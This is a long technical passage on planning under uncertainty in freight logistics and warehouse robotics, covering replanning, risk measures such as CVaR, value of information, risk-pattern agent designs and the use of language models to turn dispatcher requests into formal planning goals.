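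If a tow truck could get the stranded truck moving after $x$ hours, the short route would take $3 + 0.6x$ hours on average, and would be faster as long as a rescue took less than five hours. Ignoring breakdowns is therefore a sensible simplification when recovery is quick, but becomes a serious error as recovery gets slower. In the Bremen demonstration, the agents could recover from the refrigeration failure because a cold store was available near Kassel.

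In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) analysed which problems cause this kind of failure. According to the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), which summarises their criteria, such a problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choice must affect which path it ends up on. One choice must also make a dead end more likely than another choice does, with the goal still possible after either. If every choice carries the same risk of a dead end, knowing the probabilities doesn't help the agent.

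In their example, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Passers-by would certainly put it back up if asked. Climbing down without it carries a 40 per cent risk of a fatal fall. The single-outcome method leaves the fatal fall out of the model because it is less likely than a safe descent. The all-outcomes method prefers climbing because it takes fewer steps than asking for help.

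A third method keeps all the outcomes but gives each a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability, so that less likely outcomes are penalised more. In the roof example, climbing down safely has a penalty of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and asking for help has none, so the method correctly chooses to ask for help. It still fails in the truck example. Without a flat tyre, the short route has a penalty of $-3\ln 0.8 \approx 0.67$ and the long route $-5\ln 0.8 \approx 1.12$. The method rates the long route as worse because it counts only the most likely way of completing it, which has a probability of 33 per cent, and leaves out all the trips with a repair.

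Yoon and colleagues suggest two improvements. In hindsight optimization, the agent draws a random future that fixes in advance which legs will have a flat tyre, finds the best plan for that future and records its first action. It repeats this many times and takes the action it recorded most often. This isn't enough for the truck, because the short route is free of flat tyres in 51 per cent of futures, so the agent chooses it by a narrow margin. The method plans for each future using knowledge that the driver won't have when choosing a road.

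The other improvement, policy rollout, avoids this mistake. The agent simulates each possible first action many times, using FF-Replan for all later choices, and compares the average results. If the truck can't change routes after it sets off, the simulated trips on the short route arrive 51 per cent of the time and those on the long route always arrive, so the agent takes the long route. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on problems in which blocks can explode, and it did significantly better than plain FF-Replan.

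Sometimes no policy can avoid every dead end. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) describes this as common where actions may fail or resources are limited. Freight has both problems, since compressors break down and fish can't regain lost shelf life. The natural aim is then to find the policy most likely to reach the goal. Planning from one safe state to the next is more cautious, but requires safe states to exist.

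### Choosing again after every delivery

Replanning can also make up for a weak planner. In the Bremen simulation with twelve customers, the truck's agent could choose again after each delivery, so it compared at most $24 + 22 + \dots + 2 = 156$ options over the whole trip. That was enough to prevent every avoidable loss in 402 of the 600 runs. Jedermann and colleagues don't report how many packages the agent lost unnecessarily in the other 198, so those failures could be slight or severe.

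One reason for such losses is that the truck cannot undo a delivery. If it starts with a customer in the north, an item for a customer in the south may expire before the truck gets there. When the truck arrives in the north, all the readings match the agent's predictions, so comparing them with the model reveals no mistake. Replanning at every stop improves the remaining choices but cannot recover the time already used.

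The simulation tests this limited planner better than it tests recovery from surprises. The items started with random shelf lives, which the truck's agent knew. Jedermann and colleagues describe an extended scenario in which temperature changes use up shelf life during the trip and force the agent to replan, but give no separate results for it. They point out that choosing on the truck has a practical advantage, because the truck can continue with the proposals it already has if the connection to the remote agent fails.

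### Orders that have not arrived yet

A company that offers same-day delivery has to plan before it knows all the day's orders. The simplest approach is to plan with the known orders and replan when more arrive. This can be expensive even if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone in an outlying village places an order, and a truck takes 40 minutes to drive there and back. There is a 60 per cent chance that a neighbour will also order within the hour, and one trip to both takes 45 minutes. If the truck leaves at once, the expected driving time is $40 + 0.6 \times 40 = 64$ minutes. If it waits an hour, the expected driving time is $40 + 0.6 \times 5 = 43$ minutes. An agent that considers only known orders has no reason to wait. If it sends the truck at once, the trip takes exactly the predicted 40 minutes, so nothing triggers a review of the decision.

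*The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* (Kool, Bliek and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest built around this problem. The data came from an American grocery delivery service. Each problem covers five to nine one-hour periods, with up to 100 new orders in each. Every hour, the program decides which orders to send out and which to hold so it can combine them with later ones. It must send any order that would otherwise miss its delivery window. The number of trucks is unlimited, and the score is the total driving time.

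The ten finalists also solved a version in which they knew all the orders from the start, and the worst finalist's routes took only 0.09 per cent longer than the best one's. When orders arrived during the day, the gap between first and ninth place was 6.3 per cent. The tenth team's average was about 250 times as high as the others', evidently because of an error. The contrast between the two versions exaggerates the importance of anticipating orders, because every team had received the same excellent program for known orders, and Kool and colleagues admit that many of the problems with known orders were too small to leave room for improvement.

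The winning team compared several policies more directly in *Combinatorial Optimization enriched Machine Learning to solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* (Baty, Jungel and colleagues, 2023). They tested the policies on 25 problems, each with 20 random sequences of orders. The table shows how much more driving each policy required than a planner that knew all the orders in advance.

| Policy | Which orders it sends | Extra driving |
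|---|---|---|
| Lazy | only those that cannot wait | 74% |
| Random | those that cannot wait, and half of the others at random | 36% |
| Greedy | every known order, at once | 21% |
| One imagined future | those that share a route with an urgent order in a plan that includes invented future orders | 7.1% |
| Nine imagined futures | those that at least half of nine such plans would send | 7.0% |
| Learned | those that a trained program rates as worth the detour | 5.2% |

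The greedy policy replans using only known orders. Adding one random set of future orders to the plan removes about two-thirds of the policy's extra driving, although the invented orders rarely resemble the real ones. Baty and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the benefit of combining present and future orders on efficient routes may outweigh the inaccuracy. Adding eight more sets saves almost no further driving. Waiting as long as possible is the worst policy, probably because trucks drive past customers they could have served on the way.

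The greedy and learned policies had 90 seconds of computing time per decision, while planning with one imagined future could take ten minutes and planning with nine could take an hour and a half. A new batch of orders arrives every hour, so the policy with nine futures would fall behind unless it worked on several futures at once.

The learned policy gives each order a prize and then solves

$$\max_{y} \; \sum_{i,j} \theta_j\, y_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, y_{ij}$$

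where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if a truck drives directly from $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise, $c_{ij}$ is the cost of that drive, and $\theta_j$ is the prize for serving customer $j$. Suppose the order from the village has a prize of 25 minutes. A separate trip costs 40 minutes, so the order waits. If the neighbour then places an order that has to go out, adding the first one costs only five minutes, so it goes too.

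The team took past problems in which all the orders were known and worked out the best decision for each hour. They then trained a small neural network to set prizes that lead to the same decisions. Researchers generally expect such imitation to work badly because the decisions rely on knowledge that the agent won't have. Hindsight optimization has the same weakness in the example with the flat tyres. Imitation probably works here because there are no dead ends. Urgent orders always go out and there are always enough trucks, so the worst result of a bad guess is some extra driving.

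Anticipating orders requires a model of future demand, which can be wrong. The competitors knew the distribution the orders were drawn from. Without inputs based on that distribution, the learned policy's extra driving rose from 5.2 to 6.8 per cent. When Baty and colleagues trained the policy on problems with more or fewer orders per hour, the figure was between 6.3 and 13.1 per cent. All of these figures are well below the greedy policy's 21 per cent, so in this problem a rough forecast is much better than none.

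Kool and colleagues' results show that machine learning wasn't essential, although they conclude that all the best approaches relied on it. The third-placed team for arriving orders used simulated futures, and its routes took only 0.3 per cent longer than those of the second-placed team, which used neural networks.

Baty and colleagues acknowledge that an unlimited fleet is unrealistic. If a company with 20 trucks holds back too many orders in the morning, it may be unable to deliver them all in the evening, so waiting could lead to a dead end. Researchers still use the competition problem to test new methods. *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025), for example, uses it, again without limiting the number of trucks.

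### How one delay spreads through a robot fleet

In an automated warehouse, many robots share the same aisles, so a small delay to one can disrupt the plans of others. The usual planning method, multi-agent path finding, divides the floor into cells and time into steps, then gives each robot a path so that no two robots are in the same cell at the same time or swap cells. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) notes that standard planners assume infinite acceleration and perfect execution. A real robot has to slow down to turn, so it can fall behind schedule even if nothing breaks.

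For example, suppose robot A is scheduled to leave a crossing two seconds before robot B enters it. If A is six seconds late and B keeps to the timetable, they collide. If B waits, it is four seconds late. Robot C, which was due to enter the next aisle three seconds after B left it, is then one second late, and the robot after C may not be delayed at all. Each gap in the timetable absorbs part of the delay. With no gaps, all 30 robots in a queue would be six seconds late.

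The action dependency graph, which Wolfgang Hönig and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes this waiting automatic. It keeps the order in which the robots pass each place but drops the timetable. Each node is an action, such as moving forward or turning. An arrow from one action to another means the second cannot start until the first is complete. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) distinguishes arrows that keep a single robot's actions in sequence from arrows that connect different robots. Here, an arrow of the second kind leads from "A leaves the crossing" to "B enters the crossing". However late A is, B waits, so they don't collide and nobody has to make a new plan.

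The graph also shows how far a delay will spread. If action $v$ takes $d(v)$ seconds and starts as soon as it can, it finishes at

$$f(v) = d(v) + \max_{u \to v} f(u)$$

where the maximum covers all the actions $u$ with an arrow to $v$. If A's delay doesn't change the latest of these times, $v$ still finishes on schedule.

Waiting could cause a deadlock if the arrows formed a circle. Suppose four robots occupy a square of four cells, and each is due to move into the next robot's cell at the same time. With perfect timing they can all move, but if each must wait for the next one to leave, none ever moves. *CREST* (2026), which deals with robots that rearrange shelves, rules this out by accepting only shelf movements that would stay free of collisions after a delay of one step. Every arrow then leads to a later step in the plan, so the arrows can't form a circle. Any execution that follows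 the arrows avoids collisions.

This guarantee covers collisions between the objects in the plan. It does not cover a collision with a parcel that has fallen into the aisle, because the parcel is not in the graph. If a robot stops permanently, every action that depends on its next move can never start, so the fleet needs a new plan.

Keeping the original order can also waste time. If A is stuck at a loading station for ten minutes, B has to wait in front of an empty crossing because the plan says that A goes first. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* proposes to keep optimizing the order while the robots are moving. Letting B go first would be a small repair, provided that the new arrow doesn't complete a circle. If the delays grow large enough, an entirely new plan may be faster. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path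 Finding* (2025) uses the graph to keep an up-to-date estimate of the finishing time and predict whether a new plan is likely to shorten the work, so the agent can search for one only when it is likely to help.

Many of the graph's arrows are redundant and take up memory and communication. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) proves that the graph can leave out all wait-only actions. Such savings matter most in a warehouse where new tasks keep arriving, since the software has to rebuild the graph repeatedly.

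Researchers have recently tried to bring planning and testing closer to real warehouse conditions. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) adapts fast grid-based methods to the way automated vehicles move. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) uses detailed simulations of six working warehouses from KNAPP, a maker of warehouse systems. The simulated robots have three-dimensional shapes, obey limits on their motion and act without a common clock. An AI coding program developed the control method on one warehouse and then extended it to the other five, with the aim of completing as many orders as possible.

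These simulations can show that a control method that works on a grid fails when a robot needs room to turn. They are weaker evidence about disruptions, because whoever builds the simulation chooses how often a wheel slips. An operator would also need records of how often and for how long real robots stop.

### How quickly the agent has to react

If an error leads towards a dead end, replanning works only if the agent can finish its response first:

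$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{plan}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{dead end}}$$

In the earlier example, the refrigeration stops as the truck leaves Bremerhaven with eight hours of shelf life. Suppose the fish must reach a cold store with at least two hours of shelf life left for the rest of the trip. By the same calculation as before, it will drop below two hours about 3 hours 50 minutes after the failure. If the nearest suitable cold store is two hours away, the agent has 1 hour 50 minutes to notice the failure and choose a new route. A sensor that reports every 15 minutes leaves plenty of time to do this. A driver who checks the thermometer at a rest stop after four hours would find the failure too late, even with a faster planner.

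In the warehouse, a robot may be only seconds from its next crossing and reach it before the planner can replan for the whole fleet. The dependency graph makes it safe for the robot to wait while the planner finishes. Waiting loses time but does not usually put the robot in danger. Fish cannot be left waiting in the same way, because it keeps spoiling while the agent plans.

Watching and replanning is therefore enough when the agent can see its errors, can undo or work around them with tolerable losses, and can respond before they become permanent. The traffic jam near Bremen met all three conditions. In the flat-tyre example, the agent can see a wrong choice and replan quickly, but the truck is already stranded. With the orders from the village, the agent can't see its error because the wasted trip looks like a success, although the loss is small enough that a company might accept it.

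The response time includes the time taken by people and procedures as well as software. In Tolleson, the second Amazon drone hit the crane about nine minutes after the first. If a fleet relies on staff to ground its aircraft, it can replan only as fast as those people can find out what happened and act on it.

An agent can apply these conditions only to dangers in its model. If the model doesn't include the fact that the short route has no garages, even a planner that uses probabilities will take that route, as FF-Replan does. Before committing to a road with no way back, the agent may do better to spend resources on gathering information, even if it learns only whether there is a garage on the way.

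## How can the agent measure risk and decide what to find out?

A phone call about garages on the short route takes time, so it is worth making only if the answer could change the agent's choice. The value of the answer also depends on how the agent weighs a small chance of a bad outcome against a slightly longer trip. Average durations are a poor guide to that tradeoff.

In the earlier example of the two roads to Frankfurt, suppose the A7 has a 0.1 probability of congestion, a figure invented for illustration. The A7 takes 5 hours when clear and 8 hours when congested, while the A1 always takes 5.5 hours.

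| Measure | A7 | A1 | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean duration | 5.3 hours | 5.5 hours | A7 |
| Probability of missing a 7-hour deadline (limit: 5%) | 10% | 0% | A1 |
| Mean of the worst 20% of trips | 6.5 hours | 5.5 hours | A1 |

The limit in the second row is a chance constraint, which rules out any plan that fails too often. The measure in the third row is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Among the worst 20 per cent of trips on the A7, half are congested and half are clear, so their mean is

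$$\frac{0.1 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 5}{0.2} = 6.5 \text{ hours}$$

The result depends on $\lambda$, the share of trips that the agent counts as the worst. When $\lambda$ is at least 10 per cent, the A7's CVaR is $5 + 0.3/\lambda$ hours, so the A7 is the better road only when $\lambda$ is above 60 per cent. At 100 per cent, CVaR equals the mean.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes chance constraints and CVaR as different perspectives on risk. A chance constraint limits how often failures happen but ignores their size. Suppose 4 per cent of trips on the A7 meet a jam, and each jam adds ten hours. The A7 meets the 5 per cent limit and its mean trip time is 5.4 hours, so the chance constraint and the mean both favour it. CVaR, the mean of the worst 20 per cent of trips, is 7 hours, which favours the A1. If the customer pays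 nothing for fish that arrives after seven hours, the chance constraint is the better measure, because a 15-hour trip is no worse than an 8-hour one. If every further hour costs more, the agent should use CVaR.

CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, as *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) notes. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two loads together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Chance constraints don't meet this requirement. If each of two independent shipments has a 4 per cent chance of total loss, each passes a 5 per cent limit, but the chance of losing at least one is 7.8 per cent, so a fleet could exceed the limit even when every truck meets it.

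Looking at the worst cases leaves little data to estimate from. An operator with 50 recorded trips has ten for estimating the mean of the worst 20 per cent, and only two or three for the worst 5 per cent.

### When the agent chooses more than once

CVaR can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose loading goes wrong in Bremerhaven on 20 per cent of trips and costs four hours. Those trips take at least nine hours in total and all the others at most eight, so the delayed trips are exactly the worst 20 per cent. Before loading, the agent minimises the mean duration of those trips, so it plans to take the A7 if a delay occurs, which gives a mean of 9.3 hours, compared with 9.5 on the A1. Once a delay has occurred, the agent applies CVaR to the rest of the trip. The A7 now scores 6.5 hours and the A1 5.5, so the agent takes the A1, although it has learned nothing new about either road.

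One remedy is iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step to the results of the next step. The agent can then plan backwards from the destination, as with the Bellman equation, and has no reason to depart from its plan later. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* uses this measure for agents that plan as they go and see only part of the state.

The drawback is extra caution. Grand-Clément shows that planning with CVaR at each step is a form of worst-case planning, in which an opponent may multiply any probability by up to $1/\lambda$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the opponent can raise the chance of congestion on the A7 from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives the same 6.5 hours as before. On a trip with five legs, the opponent can raise the chance of delay on every leg. If each leg has an independent 10 per cent chance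 of a one-hour delay, the mean delay over the worst 20 per cent of trips is 1.45 hours, but iterated CVaR gives 2.5 hours.

An operator might want a measure that never makes the agent abandon its plan and that depends only on how long whole trips take and how often. According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions only the entropic risk measure does both. For a duration $C$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha C}\right]$$

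where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent dislikes long trips. The result is the certain duration that the agent would consider as bad as the uncertain one. With the duration in hours, the A7 counts as 5.34 hours at $\alpha = 0.1$ and as 5.97 hours at $\alpha = 0.9$. An agent with the first setting takes the A7, and one with the second takes the A1. Anyone who also insists on coherence has only two measures left, the mean and the worst case.

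### Risk-aware hierarchical planning

Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022), in *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*, build this attitude to risk into hierarchical task network planning. They give each action several possible costs, with a probability for each. A utility function then turns costs into a measure of how good or bad they are for the agent, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. For an agent that avoids risk, the utility of a cost $C$ is

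$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{\alpha C}$$

so each extra hour hurts more than the last. Ranking plans by this expected utility is the same as ranking them by the entropic risk measure. For an agent that seeks risk, the function is $e^{-\alpha C}/\alpha$, which gives great weight to the chance of a very short trip. A risk-neutral agent just minimises the mean cost.

In one of their examples, a diver has to return to shore. The trip takes exactly 10 minutes with an underwater glider. Without one, it takes 2 minutes with probability 0.8 and 20 minutes with probability 0.2, or 5.6 minutes on average. A risk-neutral agent sends the diver alone. By the formula above, a cautious agent sends the glider with the diver if $\alpha$ is above about 0.13 per minute.

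This choice may come several levels down in the plan. The agent first decides whether to use a glider to collect data, and only later how the diver returns. The planner therefore calculates the expected utility of each action and passes it up the hierarchy, so that the high-level choice takes the later risk into account. With the exponential form, if the costs of the steps are independent, the expected utility of a whole plan is, up to a constant, the product of the expected utilities of its steps, so the planner doesn't have to list every combination of outcomes.

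Alnazer and colleagues tested their planner on five routing problems for a self-driving vehicle, with 8 to 76 roads, and on 16 problems in which satellites take images. In the smallest routing problem, one road is icy. The most risk-seeking agent accelerates without switching on the stability system, for a 20 per cent chance of finishing the road in six hours rather than a certain ten hours. The most cautious agent switches the system on, slows down, and picks the only route on which the duration of every action is certain.

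On the largest routing problem, the risk-neutral plan averages 97.3 hours, the most cautious plan 108.6 and the most risk-seeking 125.2. Planning took up to about five minutes. In the satellite problems, the cautious agent never runs two instruments at once, because the power supply might fail. In one problem, this raises the average cost of its plan by 43 per cent.

One figure in Alnazer and colleagues' results looks wrong. They list an average of 44.1 hours for the cautious plan in the smallest routing problem, but the utility they list corresponds to 19.4 hours, and the two should agree for a plan without uncertainty. If 19.4 is correct, the cautious plan takes about an hour longer than the risk-neutral plan, which takes 18.35 hours.

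These tests show that the planner can turn different attitudes to risk into different plans. They do not show that cautious plans prevent accidents, because the modellers supplied the probabilities and the comparison ends when the plan is complete. An operator would also have to choose $\alpha$, which few dispatchers could do directly. It is easier to ask a dispatcher how long a guaranteed delay would be as bad as a 10 per cent chance of a three-hour jam, and calculate $\alpha$ from the answer.

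### An attitude that changes on the way

An agent may reasonably become more cautious as its battery runs down. For this, Alnazer and colleagues suggest a function of the amount $R$ that remains:

$$U(R) = R - \frac{D}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R}$$

The second term almost vanishes when $R$ is large, leaving the agent close to risk-neutral, but dominates when $R$ is small. In an invented example, one road uses exactly 20 per cent of a truck's charge, while another uses 15 per cent four times in five and 30 per cent otherwise, or 18 per cent on average. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $D = 10$, a fully charged truck takes the second road. A truck with 32 per cent left takes the first, because the second might leave it with only 2 per cent.

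Alnazer and colleagues' planner uses an attitude to risk that is fixed before the trip. In a master's thesis at Stuttgart, Nabakowski extended another planner, JSHOP2, to check the plan again during the trip. After each action, the program compares the actual cost with what the plan allowed for, recalculates the expected utility of the remaining steps, and replans if the change is large enough. He tested it on routes for electric vehicles, in runs where the actual cost of actions was the lowest possible, middling or the highest possible. The plans changed with the agent's attitude to risk as he intended, but computing time rose.

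This kind of replanning covers a case that a simple check on the plan's conditions misses. If the truck uses more energy than expected, the road is still open and the plan still works, but the plan may now be too risky.

A changing attitude to risk can also make up for something missing from the model, such as a four-hour wait for a tow truck when the agent runs out of charge. If the modeller includes that delay, even a risk-neutral agent will avoid the uncertain road when its battery is low. Adding the delay to the model is better when someone knows the consequences of a breakdown, but the utility function is more useful when the modeller knows only that an empty battery is very bad.

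Alnazer and colleagues also consider agents whose attitude to risk depends on past luck, as people's sometimes does. A vehicle that has met several jams on short, risky roads might start to avoid those roads. This is harder to justify. If the jams are evidence that congestion is more common than the model assumes, the agent should raise its estimate of the probability of congestion, but bad luck alone is no reason to choose differently next time.

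### What a fact is worth

An agent can reduce its risk by finding out more before it chooses. Suppose that the probability of congestion is 0.2 and that the agent cannot change roads on the way. Without further information, it takes the A1, which takes 5.5 hours. If it could learn the state of the A7 before departure, it would take the A7 when clear and the A1 otherwise, with a mean of

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 5.5 = 5.1 \text{ hours}$$

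The information saves 0.4 hours on average, so the agent should accept a delay of up to 24 minutes to get it. This saving is called the value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice with the information minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

For any probability $q$, the value is $2.5q$ hours when $q$ is below one in six and $0.5(1-q)$ hours when it is above. The value peaks at 25 minutes at the break-even point, where the agent is most likely to choose the wrong road. At $q = 0.5$, the agent knows less about the traffic, but the answer is worth only 15 minutes.

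The value also depends on what the agent will learn anyway. If both routes share the first hour and a free, reliable report will be available in Bremen, the agent can already achieve a mean of 5.1 hours, so learning the same thing in Bremerhaven adds nothing.

Unreliable information is worth less, and sometimes nothing. A report that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the road is congested, saves about 19 minutes, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time saves about 8. If the report is right only 55 per cent of the time, the probability of congestion after a report of a clear road is still 17 per cent, just above the break-even point. The agent then takes the A1 either way, so the report saves no time.

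The value of information also depends on the risk measure. With $q = 0.2$ and perfect information, the worst 20 per cent of trips are the 5.5-hour trips on the A1. The agent can already guarantee 5.5 hours by always taking the A1. An agent that considers only the worst 20 per cent would therefore place no value on a report that shortens four trips in five by half an hour. Caution makes some information more valuable to the agent, but it can also lead the agent to keep a safe choice that it could improve.

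The agent can use the same method to decide whether to ask about garages. In the flat-tyre example, the long route takes six hours on average, and the short one would take 3.6 if its stops had garages too. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they do, and will avoid the short route unless it knows they do, because the truck might get stranded. Asking saves $0.3 \times 2.4 = 0.72$ hours on average, or about 43 minutes, so a ten-minute phone call is well worth making.

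To calculate such values, the agent has to plan again for every possible answer to every question it might ask. With 30 yes-or-no questions, it has to make 60 extra plans if it considers the questions one at a time, and more than a billion if it also considers every combination of answers. An agent on the road needs to decide what to find out with less computation.

### The Bremen design for risk and knowledge

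Two chapters of *Understanding Autonomous Cooperation and Control in Logistics* (edited by Hülsmann and Windt, 2007) describe the Bremen group's approach. In the first, Lorenz and colleagues combine the five components mentioned earlier: a local model, planning, prediction, certainty ratings and risk evaluation. If the agent isn't certain enough about something, it can search for more information.

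The agent follows a common design that divides its internal state into beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). When new observations arrive, the agent updates its beliefs and generates options. The risk component then searches the beliefs about each option for known signs of danger.

It does this with risk patterns, which describe dangerous situations in general terms, with variables in place of particular objects. An invented example is "$x$ is a vehicle, $x$ carries $y$, $y$ needs cooling, and the temperature in $x$ is rising". If the agent believes that all of this is true of the Osnabrück truck and the fish, the program substitutes them for $x$ and $y$ and reports a match. Each pattern also has a gravity value, which represents the situation's worst possible result. A pattern for spoiled fish would have a higher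 value than one for a missing signature.

A match alone doesn't show that the danger is real, since the temperature reading may be wrong. The agent therefore assesses the evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, as Mansell's U-Plan did. If $m(B)$ is the weight that the evidence puts on a set of possibilities $B$, the belief in a hypothesis $H$ and its plausibility are

$$\text{Bel}(H) = \sum_{B \subseteq H} m(B) \qquad\qquad \text{Pl}(H) = \sum_{B \cap H \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

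Belief counts only the evidence that implies $H$, while plausibility counts everything compatible with it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent receives an alarm and assigns a weight of 0.6 to a refrigeration failure, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. The belief in a failure is 0.6, its plausibility is 1 and the gap between them is 0.4. In the Bremen design, the threshold at which the agent stops looking for evidence depends on the gravity value. If this pattern is serious enough to require a gap below 0.3, the agent needs more evidence, so it asks the driver. If the driver's answer adds a weight of 0.5 for a failure and leaves the rest uncommitted, the combined belief rises to 0.8 and the gap falls to 0.2. For a missing signature, the agent might accept a gap of 0.6 and not ask.

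This rule takes little computation because the agent doesn't have to plan for every answer, but it can end the search too early. If the driver's answer instead puts 0.5 on a working unit, the belief in a failure is 0.43 and its plausibility is 0.71. The gap is now 0.29, so the search ends, although the agent has two conflicting reports and may still not know whether to drive to Kassel. The rule can also continue the search for too long. If the truck has to stop at the cold store anyway, the state of the compressor doesn't affect the next decision, but the agent keeps searching because the pattern is as serious as before.

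The second chapter, by Langer, Gehrke and Herzog, partly addresses this with a rating of importance. When the risk component needs a fact, it sends the agent's knowledge component a request with an importance rating from 0 (irrelevant) to 1. The knowledge component also takes into account the probability that any source can supply the fact and the highest price the agent will accept. It chooses a source using a confidence rating from −1 (certainty that the source will lie or be mistaken) to 1 (complete trust). If the agent has not identified a source, it can use a broker, which keeps a list of sources and their reputations.

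Langer and colleagues give no formula for combining these ratings, but if the agent can express everything in minutes, it can combine them by calculating the value of information. For example, a free traffic report that is right 70 per cent of the time might be worth 8 minutes. A perfect report might be worth 24 minutes when available, but require a ten-minute wait and be available with probability 0.9. Its net value is then $0.9 \times 24 - 10 = 11.6$ minutes, so the agent should wait for it. If the wait were 15 minutes, the free report would be slightly better.

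In this design, agents can trade knowledge, and the other agent may refuse to answer. For example, a truck may refuse to tell a competitor which loading bays are free. It first considers how confidential the fact is, how far it trusts the agent that asks, and whether the two have worked together before. It may tell a close partner free of charge. This is more realistic than assuming that every agent shares what it knows, because freight companies compete, but it also means that an agent may be unable to get a fact it needs even when another agent in the network has it.

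### Repairing a plan before it fails

An agent that has found a danger can change its plan immediately or wait to see whether the plan fails. White's Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *CAMP-BDI* (2017), compares these approaches in a simulated freight network called Cargoworld. Like the Bremen agents, White's agents have beliefs, desires and intentions. Each also has a description of its own capabilities, with an estimate of how likely each activity is to succeed under various conditions.

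This estimate can reveal dangers that ordinary preconditions miss. Suppose a truck's model allows it to drive on any open road. A flooded but open road meets this precondition, although the truck may well get stuck. A reactive agent sets off and replans after something goes wrong, while White's agent checks the remaining steps of its plan in advance. If a precondition will no longer hold, or the estimated chance of success is too low, it changes that part of the plan. Agents that depend on each other also exchange these estimates, so a truck can learn that a partner is likely to fail to do its part and look for another one. An operator can set how sensitive the agent is for each type of activity.

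White ran both systems on two maps with various kinds of disruption and measured how many deliveries succeeded, and how many actions, planning runs and messages they required. He found that early repair had a significant benefit when a failed activity was likely to do lasting damage. It takes extra effort even when nothing would have gone wrong, but White found that it offset some of that effort by avoiding work on deliveries that would have failed anyway.

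The benefit depends on the damage for the same reason as in the flat-tyre example. The flooded road may be worth the risk if a tractor can soon free a trapped truck, but not if the truck would lose a whole day.

White's result comes from a simulator he built, with disruptions and consequences he chose. It is good evidence that early repair can help under those conditions, but it doesn't show how common they are on real roads. White expects operators to use his method alongside reactive replanning, which would still have to handle failures that the estimates don't predict.

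### Dangers that nobody described

Lorenz and colleagues reject the usual practice of having experts list a system's risks during design, because the finished system then can't handle new kinds of danger. A human operator could step in, but an autonomous agent has to assess such dangers itself. The objection is sound, but it also applies to their own design, because somebody has to write each risk pattern and choose its gravity value, normally before the truck leaves.

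Because a pattern contains variables, one about rising temperatures works even for a truck that joined the fleet yesterday or a cargo that nobody has shipped before. But it doesn't match if the fish is in danger because the Kassel warehouse requires a booking. White's estimates have the same limit, because they only account for conditions that somebody has included. If flooding isn't one of them, the flooded road looks as safe as any other.

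One partial remedy would be a general pattern that matches whenever events differ too much from the agent's predictions. A truck that has covered 10 km in an hour on an open motorway has some kind of problem, even if no specific pattern describes it. However, the agent would notice the problem only after it had begun, and it would need predictions to compare with its observations.

The design calls for checking the patterns against every future state the agent anticipates, but Lorenz and colleagues admit that their system could not yet make such predictions. They still had to integrate planning, and were considering hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks, two standard ways of reasoning about uncertain events, to model the risk of a complete process. Their chapter reports no tests of the risk component. Without prediction, the system could report a jam that the truck had already reached,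 but could not predict that a jam forming 100 km ahead would make the fish late. The truck might already have passed the last exit before the jam by the time a pattern matched.

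## What happens when a language model does the planning?

An experienced dispatcher would suspect that a cold store might insist on a booking, even without a written risk pattern. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more text, contain much of this kind of background knowledge. An operator can use one to translate a request into a formal model for a conventional planner, to write the plan itself, or to run an operation for weeks, choosing each action as the situation develops. In each case, part of the world model is stored in the network's numerical weights, where nobody can read it, instead of in files that engineers wrote.

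### From a request to a formal model

A classical planner needs its goal in a formal language like PDDL, which few dispatchers can write. *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that accepts requests in ordinary English and images such as satellite photographs. Vision software picks out relevant details, like a damaged runway. A language model turns the request into a PDDL goal, an off-the-shelf planner looks for a plan, and another program checks the plan against safety rules and resource limits.

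If the language model misreads the request, the planner may find a valid plan for the wrong problem. In one example, an operator writes that a blocked route between two airports "needs to be shown". This could mean that the operator wants to see the route, or that the database should list it as closed. The agent therefore estimates the probability that it has correctly classified the request as a question to the database, a change to the database or a planning problem.

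For this estimate, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to convert each request, together with the language model's interpretation of it, into a point in a space with many dimensions. Training on 400 labelled examples pulls requests of the same kind into a cluster. Another 200 labelled examples show how reliable the clusters are. If $d$ is the distance from a new request to the centre of the nearest cluster, the estimate is

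$$\hat p = 1 - \frac{\Pr[\text{within } d \mid \text{another kind}]\;\Pr[\text{another kind}]}{\Pr[\text{within } d]}$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the share of examples within that distance that belong to the cluster. To use invented figures, if 60 examples lie within $d$ of the centre of the planning cluster and 57 of them are planning requests, the estimate is 0.95. If the estimate is above the operator's threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it first asks a question, such as whether to minimise cost or time.

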